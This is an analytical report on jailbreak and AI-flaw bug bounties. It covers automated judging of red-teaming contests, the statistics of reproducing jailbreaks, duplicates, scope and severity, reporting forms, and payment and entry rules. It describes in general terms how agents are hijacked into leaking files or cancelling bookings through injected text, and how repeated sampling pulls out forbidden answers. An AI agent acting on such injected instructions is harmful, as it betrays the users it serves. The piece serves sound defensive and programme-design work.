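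The same rate of judging errors distorts the results more for a model that is harder to break. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, 11.4% of attempts broke the most vulnerable model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 0.3% broke the most resistant, GPT-6.1 Terra. If a judge assessed every attempt and wrongly passed one failure in a thousand, false successes would make up less than 1% of the recorded breaks for Nemotron and about a third for GPT-6.1 Terra. As safeguards improve, a company that pays for each success would spend a growing share of its bounty money on false successes.

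After the spring 2025 contest, the organisers used a stricter judge to choose attacks for a permanent test. They instructed it to reject entries in which the contestant had supplied the forbidden content or deceived the agent about the facts, and to give unclear cases a low score. This closes the known loopholes, but contestants can presumably find others. A stricter judge will also reject more real successes, which leads to more appeals.

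In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, most settings had two tests, and an attack usually had to pass both to succeed. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply to the user from 0 to 10. The code is much harder to fool with clever wording, since the agent either took the action or did not. But the language model's score still decided many cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply passed the second test only about 24% of the time, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 after experience with earlier contests and did not test whether a different mark would have been more accurate.

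### What a fixed rule leaves out

An automated judge can quickly decide whether an agent broke a rule written beforehand, and it applies the same wording to everyone. But the result depends heavily on the rule. In that contest's second test, the language model checked that the agent had hidden the attack from the user, so an attack usually counted as failed if the agent did something harmful and then admitted it. The organisers had good reason to study hidden attacks, but a company would still want to hear about an agent that sends a user's private files to a stranger and tells the user afterwards.

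Novelty is harder to put into a rule. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and setting, but kept entries that differed by even one character. When they later grouped the successful attacks by similarity, they found a set of 63 nearly identical ones, all from the same person, covering 21 settings and nine models. A bounty programme might reasonably treat the set as one important discovery, or as 63 if it paid for each success. Software can group similar attacks, as it did here, but somebody has to decide how similar they must be to count as duplicates, and attacks worded differently may exploit the same weakness.

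Success in a contest also doesn't prove that an attack would matter outside it. The organisers asked AI companies to switch off the extra filters they normally run around their models. Contestants could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker often wouldn't have. Each attack needed to work only once, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Some would probably fall short of the 50% success rate that OpenAI requires for hijacked agents in its open programme.

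Software can still help judge how important an attack is. The researchers ran 2,679 successful attacks against up to 15 models to see how widely they worked. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Similar experiments after the spring 2025 contest cost only about $1,000 in computing. These tests show how widely an attack works, but not how much damage it would do or whether the company already knew about it.

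The proposal to let language models grade bounty submissions therefore makes most sense for findings that fit a rule the company has already written. A judge with 44 rules could not have rewarded the policy researcher at DEF CON, whose report was valuable because the documentation did not cover legal advice. Anthropic's February 2025 challenge had the same limitation.

Gray Swan still uses people for work that its judges can't do. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a $300,000 contest that opened in October 2026, with new settings each week until 2 November. Gray Swan and outside testers try to break out of each simulated environment themselves, and the company monitors what the agents do in it. The rules require a person to operate each agent under test, and Gray Swan bars people from future contests if they ignore an agent that misbehaves.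 Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models because the work has become more technical. But 4,508 people entered the November contest, so harder targets do not yet seem to have reduced the number who try.

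## How checking a jailbreak report differs from checking a code report

Contest organisers can use software to judge tens of thousands of entries because they define success beforehand. A reviewer in an ordinary bounty programme also has to work out whether the flaw reproduces, whether it is new and in scope, how serious it is, and whether anyone can fix it. Some of these points are easier to check for jailbreak reports than for code reports, and others are much harder.

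### Does it reproduce?

A reviewer can often rerun a jailbreak in seconds by pasting the hunter's prompt into the model, which the company already has running. To test a code report, the reviewer may have to build an old version of the program with the right libraries and settings, then read the code for hours if the bug doesn't appear.

In *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025), eight security experts tried to reproduce 150 known vulnerabilities from public proof-of-concept reports. Following the report alone worked for only 42 (28%). The main obstacles were setting up the software and missing information. Combining several reports and using a language model to fill the gaps and diagnose errors raised the share to 78.7%. Maintainers on huntr described similar problems to Ayala and colleagues. One said some reports were impossible to reproduce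 without the hunter's own tools, and two wanted bounty platforms to provide a test environment.

Reproducing a code flaw by hand can take a long time. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory-error vulnerabilities, about ten hours each, and reproduced 54.9% of them. The system presented in *NICE* reduces this work by having a hunter submit a short text file describing the vulnerable computer, from which anyone can rebuild it years later, and a script that carries out the attack. Software then checks for a definite result, such as a crash record or an ordinary user who has gained administrator powers. AI agents working without human help reproduced 54.5% of 110 known vulnerabilities this way, at an average cost of $0.73 per vulnerability. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), agents reproduced flaws in the Linux kernel,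 the core of that operating system, in tens of minutes and for a few dollars each.

These vulnerabilities were all real, but many reports in a bounty queue describe flaws that don't exist. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, of which 15 are real, about the rate at curl in 2026. An agent that reproduces 54.5% of real flaws would confirm about eight, leaving seven real flaws among the 92 reports it could not reproduce. The maintainers could start fixing the eight immediately, but they could not safely close the other 92 reports.

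Once a code test is running, the result is usually clear because the program either crashes or doesn't. Some code flaws depend on timing and appear only occasionally, but inconsistent results are normal with language models. A model generates text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one try and a forbidden answer on the next.

### How many reruns are enough?

If something happens with probability p on each try, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the library's chatbot names the murderer 1% of the time. A hunter who asks 200 times has an 87% chance of getting the name at least once, and can then send a genuine screenshot. A reviewer who tries the same prompt ten times has less than a 10% chance of seeing the name, and so has good reason to answer that the problem does not reproduce, even though the hunter reported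 it honestly.

A hunter may not need a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a small open model, 100 times each without trying to get round its safeguards. Every request succeeded at least once under a crude check that counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. A stricter judge, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted half of the requests as successes. Even that could be too many, since 100 answers per request give the judge 100 chances to count a failure as a success.

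*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times while varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts got different verdicts on different tries. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely word, 5% to 12% did, partly because the judge scoring the responses was inconsistent. Larger commercial models may be more consistent, but a reviewer who tries a prompt once at different settings from the hunter's could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

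It is fairer to set the number of reruns and the pass mark in advance. For reports of hijacked agents, OpenAI requires the misbehavior to occur at least 50% of the time, though its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts. The table shows an exploit's chance of passing if it has to work in at least half of the reruns.

| How often the exploit truly works | 10 reruns | 20 reruns | 100 reruns |
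|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | almost 0% |
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |
| 70% | 95% | 98% | almost 100% |

With ten reruns, the reviewer would wrongly reject more than a third of exploits that work half the time, and would pass 15% of those that work only 30% of the time. A hundred reruns would nearly eliminate mistakes about exploits well above or below the threshold, but they wouldn't help exploits right at the threshold, which need a lower pass mark. If 40 successes out of 100 were enough, an exploit that works half the time would have a 98% chance of passing, and one that works 30% of the time would have about a 2% chance.

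The time that extra reruns take depends on what the reviewer is looking for. Software can check 100 runs to see whether an agent sent a private file to a stranger. But if a person needs two minutes to read each answer, ten reruns take 20 minutes and 100 take more than three hours, at which point a jailbreak report is no longer quicker to check than a code report. An automated judge could read the answers instead, but it would be prone to the kinds of mistakes that contestants exploited at Gray Swan. Reviewers can also save time by stopping once the result is certain. If the pass mark is five out of ten, six failures are enough to reject an invented jailbreak.

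### When the model changes before the review

The company may have changed the model or its filters since the hunter found the flaw. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that users of online services often can't see which version they are using, and that a problem may no longer be reproducible after the company has dealt with it. A failed rerun could therefore mean that the report was false, that the behaviour is rare, or that the company has since fixed it.

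Curl's maintainers can download the version of curl that a report names. For most commercial models, only the company can bring back an old version, and it would have to restore the old filters and settings too.

Reviewers can partly rely on the company's own records instead of rerunning the prompt. The records can expose invented evidence, and they may also show how many times the hunter tried the same prompt and failed. If they do, the reviewer can use them to estimate the success rate.

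A jailbreak that works most of the time is easier to reproduce than a typical code flaw, but one that works once in a hundred tries may be harder to reproduce than a code flaw with a good proof of concept.

### Is it new?

Programmers can usually trace a code flaw to particular lines. If two hunters attack the photo site's private albums with different scripts, a single missing check explains both reports, and adding that check stops both scripts. This kind of overlap is common. Dang and colleagues found public proofs of concept for 49,667 CVEs, and nearly half of those CVEs had more than one. The shared CVE number shows that they concern the same flaw. Where a CVE had several written proofs of concept, they found near-copies in only about 16% of cases, so comparing the wording would have missed most of the overlap.

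A jailbreak can't be traced to a faulty line of code, and it has no widely used public ID number like those assigned to software flaws. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI companies publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. If two hunters get the murderer's name out of the chatbot with very different prompts, they may have found two weaknesses or the same one twice, and software that groups attacks by wording can't determine which.

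A company could test whether two jailbreak reports are duplicates by blocking the first prompt and seeing whether the second still works. But a broad filter might stop two unrelated attacks, and a narrow one might stop only the first wording of a single attack. The second hunter would also have to wait for the fix to learn whether the report counted as a duplicate. Novelty is therefore easier to check in code, at least for somebody who knows the program well.

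### Is it in scope?

A reviewer can often tell whether a code report is in scope by looking up the affected website or program on a published list. Whether a jailbreak is in scope depends largely on which jailbreaks the company accepts. If the company excludes them all, the reviewer can decide even faster.

Many companies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI companies and found 11 mentions of jailbreaking, of which only three put it in scope. The companies' reasons for excluding various AI problems largely match the difficulties a reviewer would face. Eight said such reports showed no clear impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said the problem could not be reproduced consistently. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the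 problem.

A company that accepts jailbreak reports has to decide whether each answer broke its rules. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the true standard, such as an expert's ruling on the company's policy, from the person or software that stands in for the expert. Improving that stand-in won't help much if the policy is vague. In Larsen's tests, requests for copyrighted text produced by far the least consistent verdicts, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were unstable. Larsen suggests that training gives models clearer guidance about self-harm. Where the rules are unclear, reports may therefore be hard to reproduce and hard to classify as in or out of scope.

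For some reports, even sending the evidence could be illegal. Longpre and colleagues give the example of sexual images of children, which can be a crime to possess whether they are real or AI-generated. Few of the reporting systems they studied gave hunters any guidance on this.

### How serious is it?

A reviewer can see that a program crashed or a file leaked, but people may still disagree about how much it matters. Zheng and colleagues describe two reports, with nearly identical proofs of concept, about websites that lacked the same protection against hidden pages that capture a visitor's clicks. Palo Alto Software fixed the flaw and paid the hunter. The open-source project Kubernetes closed its report as informative because the clicks could not change anything sensitive.

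The reviewer of a jailbreak report first has to check whether the dangerous-looking answer is correct. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) built an automated checker that splits an answer into steps, searches the web for evidence about each one and checks whether the steps would work in that order. They ran it on samples of answers that four public benchmarks had counted as successful jailbreaks. On three of the four benchmarks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers.

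Correct steps can be useless in the wrong order. A bread recipe that puts the dough in the oven before adding the yeast includes every step, but it won't make a proper loaf. When the researchers rearranged harmless how-to instructions into an unworkable order, three of the five existing judging methods they tested changed their verdicts no more than 17% of the time.

The new checker also made many mistakes. It accepted 42% of 154 answers that models had deliberately written to look harmful but be wrong, compared with 57% to 96% for the existing methods. Nobody had confirmed that every answer was wrong, so the true error rates may be somewhat lower.

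Reviewers can't assume that jailbroken answers are nonsense, though. Researchers at Anthropic tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026). The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, but the much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could think at length. Choosing from a list of answers is easier than writing instructions that work, and the losses tended to be larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Still, as models improve, companies will have less reason to hope that a jailbreak has made the answer worse.

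A specialist may therefore have to decide whether the answer is right, and then whether it gives a wrongdoer anything new, which is the capability-gain question in Anthropic's severity scale. A programmer can run an exploit on a spare computer, but the specialist usually can't settle the matter by experiment, since a chemist, for example, can't responsibly make a nerve agent to test a recipe. Severity is much easier to judge for code, and also for hijacked agents, whose actions leave a record.

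### Can it be fixed?

After fixing a code flaw, a maintainer can run the hunter's proof of concept on the new version and keep it as a permanent test. The fix may be hard to write, as maintainers on huntr found, but the maintainer can usually tell whether it stopped the reported attack. An AI company can sometimes block a jailbreak by updating a filter. Otherwise it may have to retrain the model, which takes longer and can change how the model behaves elsewhere.

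Because a model's answers vary randomly, a fix is also harder to test. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak now succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The tester should also try paraphrases, which a filter that stops the reported prompt may miss. Finally, the tester should check that harmless requests still get through, since fewer did after Anthropic blocked Amazon's method.

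So a code fix is easier to verify but may be more work overall. An AI company can automate those 300 attempts, and one round of retraining might deal with hundreds of jailbreaks, whereas most code flaws need their own patch. A company's staff might therefore handle a large number of genuine jailbreaks more easily than a volunteer project could handle as many genuine code flaws.

### Standard forms for AI flaws

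Some of these difficulties arise because the hunter left out information. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and other researchers argued that people outside AI companies need better ways to report AI flaws. Some of them have since helped build FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form. To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

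The existing forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one of MITRE's. AI developers said they needed to know the model, its version and how the hunter reached it. People can use Claude, for example, on its website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. The developers said they also needed to know where the hunter was, since laws differ between countries. Most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left the other details to a free-text box. Only two asked whether the hunter had already published the flaw or planned to.

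The FLARE-AI form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. Hunters first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next. If the flaw involves abuse material, the form stops there and directs the hunter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the hunter can download the finished report in a machine-readable format or send it to several developers, databases and security agencies at once.

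A form like this could save a reviewer from writing back to ask which version the hunter used. It could also help when one jailbreak works on several companies' models, since each company would receive the same details. For jailbreaks, it would also be useful to require how many times the hunter tried the final prompt and how many times it worked. A reviewer who reads that it worked 3 times out of 200 will know that ten reruns will probably all fail.

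But a form can't make people tell the truth, as curl's question about AI use showed, and a language model can fill in 30 fields as easily as six. Sending reports to many places could also make a flood worse, since one worthless report sent to ten companies would take up ten reviewers' time. Longpre and colleagues improved the form after security researchers tried early versions on real flaws, but they haven't yet measured whether it speeds up triage or changes how many reports people send.

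### Would a fixed set of questions solve the problem?

Anthropic and OpenAI avoid many of these difficulties in their vetted programmes by choosing the forbidden questions themselves. The list defines the scope, specialists can write one marking guide before any reports arrive, and the company knows exactly which model and filters it is testing. With this arrangement, staff on Anthropic's open challenge had to examine only a handful of claims closely. A company worried mainly about overload could reasonably accept only reports that address its own list of questions.

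The result of a jailbreak test depends on how many tries the hunter gets. A method that works 5% of the time on each of ten questions has practically no chance of clearing all ten with one try per question, but about a 62% chance with 60 tries per question. Chouldechova and colleagues warn against comparing success rates measured in such different ways. They liken this to comparing survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. A programme can deal with this by limiting retries, or by requiring the winning method to pass again from the beginning.

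The marking guide can show that an answer covers the expected topics, but not that the instructions would work. A fixed set of questions also doesn't show whether two winning methods exploit the same weakness or how to fix it.

A bounty's biggest omission is whatever nobody thought to ask about. A bounty for universal jailbreaks on weapons questions would not have covered Amazon's finding about Fable 5, which Anthropic called a potential "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Even if the finding was minor, somebody had to read the report and test the claim to establish that.

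Companies can open a second channel for unexpected findings, as Anthropic did for cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned. Reports sent there come without an agreed question or a marking guide, so a person has to spend much more time on each one. If jailbreak reports do flood in, they will probably affect that channel first.

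## How payment, credit and entry rules change the number of weak reports

Standard forms and automated judges can make jailbreak reports quicker to check, but hunters decide how many to send. Programmes can influence that decision by changing what they pay, whom they credit and who may submit.

### What a weak report is worth to its sender

A hunter who cares only about money should send a report whenever

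chance of payment × reward > cost of writing the report

Suppose the reward is $500 and a report takes $60 worth of effort. The report is worth sending if it has more than a 12% chance of being paid. If an AI model can produce it for $1, the chance only has to be above 0.2%.

This sum does not include the cost of reviewing reports. If each review costs the company $50, it spends about $420 on reviews for every rewarded report when reports have a 12% chance of earning a reward, and $25,000 when they have a 0.2% chance.

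Cutting the reward does little to stop reports this cheap. To raise the break-even chance of payment for a $1 report back to 12%, the company would have to cut the reward to about $8. A much smaller cut could drive away careful hunters. Suppose a specialist spends $2,000 worth of time on a 12% chance of finding a serious flaw. With a $20,000 reward, the search earns $2,400 on average, but with a $5,000 reward it earns only $600, so the specialist stops. Someone sending $1 reports carries on, because at the lower reward each report needs only a 0.02% chance of payment to break even.

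Ending payment removes the financial motive, and curl's false reports faded after it stopped paying. But some submitters want feedback rather than money. When Bugcrowd investigated its March 2026 flood, it linked some of the accounts to security firms that seemed to be training AI systems. The firms sent thin reports from several accounts and used the reviewers' verdicts to teach their systems what counts as a valid flaw. Rejections help with this training too, so a smaller bounty would not deter these firms.

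### A $50,000 prize for a jailbreak

OpenAI's vetted biology programme offers a $50,000 prize, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning it is worth $50, and an attempt that costs $1 is worth making if its chance of winning is better than one in 50,000.

The real chance of success may be lower. Anthropic's later vetted programmes produced about one complete success per 340,000 attempts. At that rate, an attempt at a $50,000 prize would be worth about 15 cents on average, which might still cover the cost of a short automated attempt. This estimate is rough because hunters build on their earlier attempts and a company may pay only the first winner.

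A large prize gives people a reason to make many weak attempts. Whether these overwhelm the company depends on whether people have to review them. If 100,000 failed attempts arrive as written reports and each takes 30 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes 50,000 hours. If an automated judge screens them first and wrongly passes one in a thousand, people have to read 100 reports, which takes 50 hours.

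An automated judge also discourages weak reports, because a hunter who can see at once that an attempt failed has little reason to write it up. Without a judge, the hunter can hope that a reviewer will be more generous, and at $1 a report, even a small chance of acceptance can make submitting worthwhile.

### Credit and secrecy

Code programmes can offer hunters public credit as well as money. OpenAI (2025) assigns CVEs to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, and names whoever reported the flaw if they wish. Its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks. A hunter who wins the biology prize gets far more money than hunters get for most code flaws, but has signed a non-disclosure agreement and can't freely tell an employer about it.

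Jailbreaks don't qualify for CVEs, so hunters can't collect CVEs by reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI, and this probably removes one cause of weak reports. CVEs were part of the reason for diverted focus on huntr, and some of curl's hunters still wanted them after the payments ended.

But secrecy may lead hunters who want recognition to post jailbreaks online instead of reporting them. The company then has to investigate the claim without the details a good report would contain, and attackers may learn the method.

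There is little evidence for the conjecture that secrecy pushes hunters to publish their jailbreaks. Pliny published a jailbreak of Fable 5 but might have done so anyway, and nobody appears to have studied whether non-disclosure agreements lead people to publish. Reputation also mattered much less than money to the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed. A company could test the conjecture by naming successful hunters while keeping their methods secret, then seeing whether fewer jailbreaks appear on social media first.

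### Why hunters don't check their own reports

Weak reports were common long before language models. HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs*, posted before March 2016, compared the share of useful reports at three large programmes: 4% at GitHub, 5% at Facebook and 7% at Google. These rates are similar to curl's in 2025, though the companies may have counted differently.

Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, explained the problem with a simple model. A hunter spends time t looking for possible flaws and time v checking them. The hunter's gain is

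bounty × number of valid flaws found − value of time × (t + v)

Checking reports takes time and only removes false ones, which the hunter can send without penalty. The hunter therefore makes the most money by sending everything unchecked.

In the researchers' numerical example, a valid report is worth 10 to the company, processing any report costs 1, and a fifth of hunters' discoveries are real. With no other rule, the best bounty is 2.07. For each real flaw, the company reads five reports and is left with 10 − 2.07 − 5 = 2.93. If hunters discarded the four false reports before submitting, it would be left with 10 − 2.07 − 1 = 6.93.

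Laszka and colleagues compared three ways to get hunters to check their reports before sending them. The company can accept reports only from hunters with a high enough share of valid reports, limit how many reports each hunter sends, or deduct money for each invalid report. The researchers call the deduction a validation reward, because hunters who check keep more of their bounties. The table shows the greatest improvement in the company's net benefit.

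| Rule | All hunters equally good at checking | Some hunters much worse at checking |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum share of valid reports | 70% | 31% |
| Limit on number of reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

The deduction works best for a mixed group because each hunter can decide how much checking is worthwhile. The limit on numbers is the riskiest rule, since a limit that is slightly too strict can leave the company worse off than it would be with no rule. If the bounty is too low, none of the three rules helps, and strict rules can drive hunters away.

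The researchers chose these numbers as an example and did not measure them at a real company. They also assumed that a hunter's record stays with the hunter, but at curl people could open a new account after a ban.

### Track records, limits and identity checks

In March 2016, HackerOne introduced a minimum track record for hunters, measured by their "signal", which is roughly the average number of reputation points they earn per report. One fixed flaw (+7) and one report closed as not applicable (−5) give a signal of 1.0. HackerOne's *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* says that 28% of reports were spam or not applicable, and that a tenth of hunters had sent half of those. Blocking that tenth would have cut the share to about 16% if they had never sent anything useful.

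HackerOne did not report the actual result in that post. Laszka and colleagues credit the signal requirement and a related limit with reducing invalid reports to around 25%. But HackerOne's figure was already 28% before the requirement took effect, so most of the improvement they describe must have come from earlier measures, such as reputation scores.

A programme can now set its threshold anywhere from −1.0 to 7.0, according to HackerOne's *Signal Requirements*. Hunters get three trial reports in total for all the programmes whose thresholds they don't meet. They get all three back when reviewers confirm any of their reports, and one back if a trial report duplicates a confirmed flaw that was not yet public. Otherwise they have to wait 90 days after the third trial report for more. An honest beginner who misreads the scope three times could therefore be locked out of these programmes for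 90 days, while an account that sends only worthless reports can still send them about a dozen a year.

Some programmes are stricter. The web tool Node.js received more than 30 reports in the month to 15 January 2026, more than its security team could handle, and began to require a HackerOne signal score of 1.0. New hunters could still report as usual at first, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). On 19 February it stopped accepting HackerOne reports from new hunters with no signal and told them to contact its security staff on Slack, a chat service. A determined newcomer can still reach the team, but someone there has to read the message.

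Apple capped the number of open reports in August 2026 after unvalidated AI findings flooded its queue. Ticong (2026), in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*, notes concerns that credible reports would be delayed. A hunter who has used up the allowance on minor flaws might have to hold back a serious one.

Limits on each account don't work if people can open as many accounts as they like. Bugcrowd now requires proof of identity from anyone who has sent ten invalid reports, and may suspend an account for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row if the sender let AI do the work without checking its output. One account could still take up five to ten hours of reviewers' time before the identity check, based on Elastic's estimate of review times. Between July and September 2026, HackerOne began requiring hunters to verify their identity before submitting to any bounty programme.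 This makes it harder to come back under a new name, but it also shuts out people who need to stay anonymous or live in a country where the check is unavailable.

Reports to HackerOne kept increasing despite these measures. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that the platform received 130% more reports in the third quarter than a year earlier, a record. Lee, who runs HackerOne's triage operations, says the share of useful reports is improving but gives no figure. The total might have grown faster without the rules, so we can't tell how many weak reports they prevented.

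HackerOne seems to have kept up mainly by processing reports faster. In October it triaged about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, and AI agents processed close to half of the total volume. The agents close clear cases of spam, duplicates and reports that need no action. If the hunter comments on an automatic closure, a person reviews the report, which protects honest newcomers but also lets everyone else reach a reviewer with little effort.

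### Fees and deposits

A fee is the most direct way to make senders consider the reviewer's time. Willison (2025) quotes a post by curl's founder saying the team would charge people for wasting its time if it could. Laszka and colleagues wrote in 2016 that nobody had adopted an earlier proposal for such a fee because it would deter many hunters.

A refundable deposit puts off fewer of them. Cantina keeps a hunter's deposit if the report is spam or low-effort AI work, but returns it if the hunter made an honest mistake. If a hunter loses the deposit whenever a report fails, the report is worth sending when

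chance of payment > (cost of writing + deposit) / (reward + deposit)

Suppose a program pays $500 for an accepted report and keeps a $20 deposit if it rejects the report. A report that takes $1 of effort then needs about a 4% chance of acceptance to break even, up from 0.2% without the deposit. A report that takes $60 of effort needs 15%, up from 12%, so the deposit would hardly affect a careful hunter.

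Deposits work less well with very large prizes. If a jailbreak reward is $50,000 and the deposit is $20, an attempt that costs $1 is still worth making with about a 0.04% chance of winning. To raise that threshold to 4%, the company would have to ask for a deposit of nearly $2,100, which many students and people in poorer countries couldn't afford to risk. Even a small deposit is difficult for someone without an ordinary bank account. Hunters also have to trust the reviewer to recognise an honest mistake, and that trust may be weak if the organisation that judges the report keeps the forfeited deposit.

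### Proof and stricter scope

Requiring a working proof of concept mainly makes false reports less likely to succeed. An AI model can describe an imaginary flaw for $1, but it normally can't demonstrate one on a real system. The rule also saves reviewers time, since they can close any report that lacks a demonstration.

When GitHub introduced this rule in May 2026, it said hunters could use AI as long as they checked the results. It also warned that it would mark reports on excluded subjects as not applicable, which lowers the hunter's signal. Minor findings that lead GitHub to improve its code or documentation now earn branded gifts instead of cash. Akgul and colleagues found that hunters care little for such gifts, so the change should discourage people from looking for trivial flaws.

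Some honest hunters can't meet the proof requirement safely. In *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) describe how the security company GitGuardian reported leaked private keys. Reviewers closed the reports as "informative" because GitGuardian had not shown that the keys could do harm, but using them would have meant attacking somebody's system. A similar rule for jailbreaks could require hunters to obtain more dangerous material than they need to show that the safeguards failed. Asking for the full conversation and the number of failed attempts would be safer, and the company can compare both with its own records.

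Stricter scope rules can also exclude reports of real harm. GitHub generally won't pay for reports of prompt injection hidden in material that users chose to give an AI tool, because it considers that they decided to trust the material. If a library's chatbot cancelled a reader's reservations after reading a hostile book review, GitHub might by the same reasoning blame the reader for asking about the reviews. OpenAI and Google may pay for reports of such attacks.

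### Higher pay for better hunters

In July, GitHub split its programme into a public one and a permanent private one for invited hunters. The new rates apply to reports sent from 27 July 2026:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited hunters |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Hunters qualify for GitHub's private programme with one critical flaw, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub says hunters will earn more "by submitting better" and promises the invited group faster replies. It does not appear to have published any results yet.

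Newcomers bear much of the cost. Someone who qualifies with four medium flaws earns $8,000 for work that would have paid an invited hunter $30,000. A student who wants experience may accept that, but an expert from another field might not bother. The lower public rates probably won't deter people who send $1 reports, so GitHub has to rely on its proof and signal rules to deter them.

Jailbreak programmes often invite people based on their applications rather than on flaws they have already found, so a talented amateur with no affiliation or experience to list may never get the chance to build a record.

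OpenAI raised its rewards for security flaws in November 2026 instead of splitting its programme. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, according to Pogorelec. OpenAI can also multiply the basic reward for a good report, such as one with a reliable proof of concept, and it gives regular hunters larger bonuses through a five-level loyalty scheme.

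It is too early to know the results. Quadrupling the reward should make a report worth sending at a quarter of the previous chance of payment. The quality bonus doesn't counteract this, because it raises the payment for a good report without adding any fee or effort to sending a worthless one. In the 2016 model's terms, the bonus gives hunters a reason to write up real flaws well, but not to discard false ones.

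OpenAI raised its top security reward to $100,000 in March 2025, by which time it had rewarded 209 reports in almost two years, according to Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. A year later the total was 409, so the monthly rate of rewarded reports had roughly doubled. This is only weak evidence that the higher reward drew more reports, because OpenAI's products and AI hacking tools had also changed a great deal, and the totals leave out rejected reports. Oyama and colleagues cite an older analysis of more than 3,800 monthly records from HackerOne programmes, which found that larger bounties brought in few extra reports, but its data end in 2020, when reports took more effort to write.

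### Rules that keep out good hunters

Oyama and colleagues used a mathematical model to ask whether entry rules really help the companies they protect. In the model, expert hunters race criminals to find the same severe flaws. Rules such as deposits and proof requirements make it more costly to be a hunter, but don't affect criminals, who never send reports. Experts keep joining until

expected gain for each expert = cost imposed by the rules

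As more experts compete for the same rewards, each one's expected gain falls. Stricter rules drive some experts away until those who remain can expect enough reward to make up for the added burden. The company then processes fewer reports and pays fewer bounties, but criminals are more often the first to find a vulnerability.

In the main example, stricter rules reduce the number of experts from about 26 to 9. If reports cost nothing to process, the rules raise the company's total costs by 9% because of the extra attacks. The rules save more as processing becomes more expensive. The company breaks even when the processing burden reaches about 0.21 on the model's scale, and its total costs fall by 6% at 0.4. The break-even point is higher for companies that would lose more from an attack, and reaches 0.85 when an attack costs about three times as much as in the main example.

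These results assume that the company leaves its bounty unchanged. In the main example, a company that adjusts its bounty never benefits from stricter rules, since it could already have reduced the number of hunters by paying less. The platform may also fail to notice that hunters as a group are finding fewer flaws, because each remaining expert wins more often and the average results per hunter improve.

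The model contains no spam, so it is of limited use for understanding floods. Oyama and colleagues assume that the number of reports rises with experts' effort and that every report costs the same to process. They therefore leave out the rules' main benefit, which is stopping worthless reports. They also chose values under which criminals win most races, and more plausible values lower the break-even point to between 0.03 and 0.20. Hunters and criminals may be looking for different flaws.

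They do offer a test that a company can apply to its own records. A rule has definitely helped if

money saved > cost of one attack × fall in the number of valid severe reports

Suppose a rule saves $100,000 a year and the company receives four fewer severe reports. If each attack would cost $20,000, the rule saves more than it loses even if criminals find all four flaws. If each attack would cost $1 million, the test is inconclusive because criminals might find none of them. A single missed report of a jailbreak that could help somebody make a biological weapon might lead to so much harm that almost no saving in reviewers' time would pass the test.

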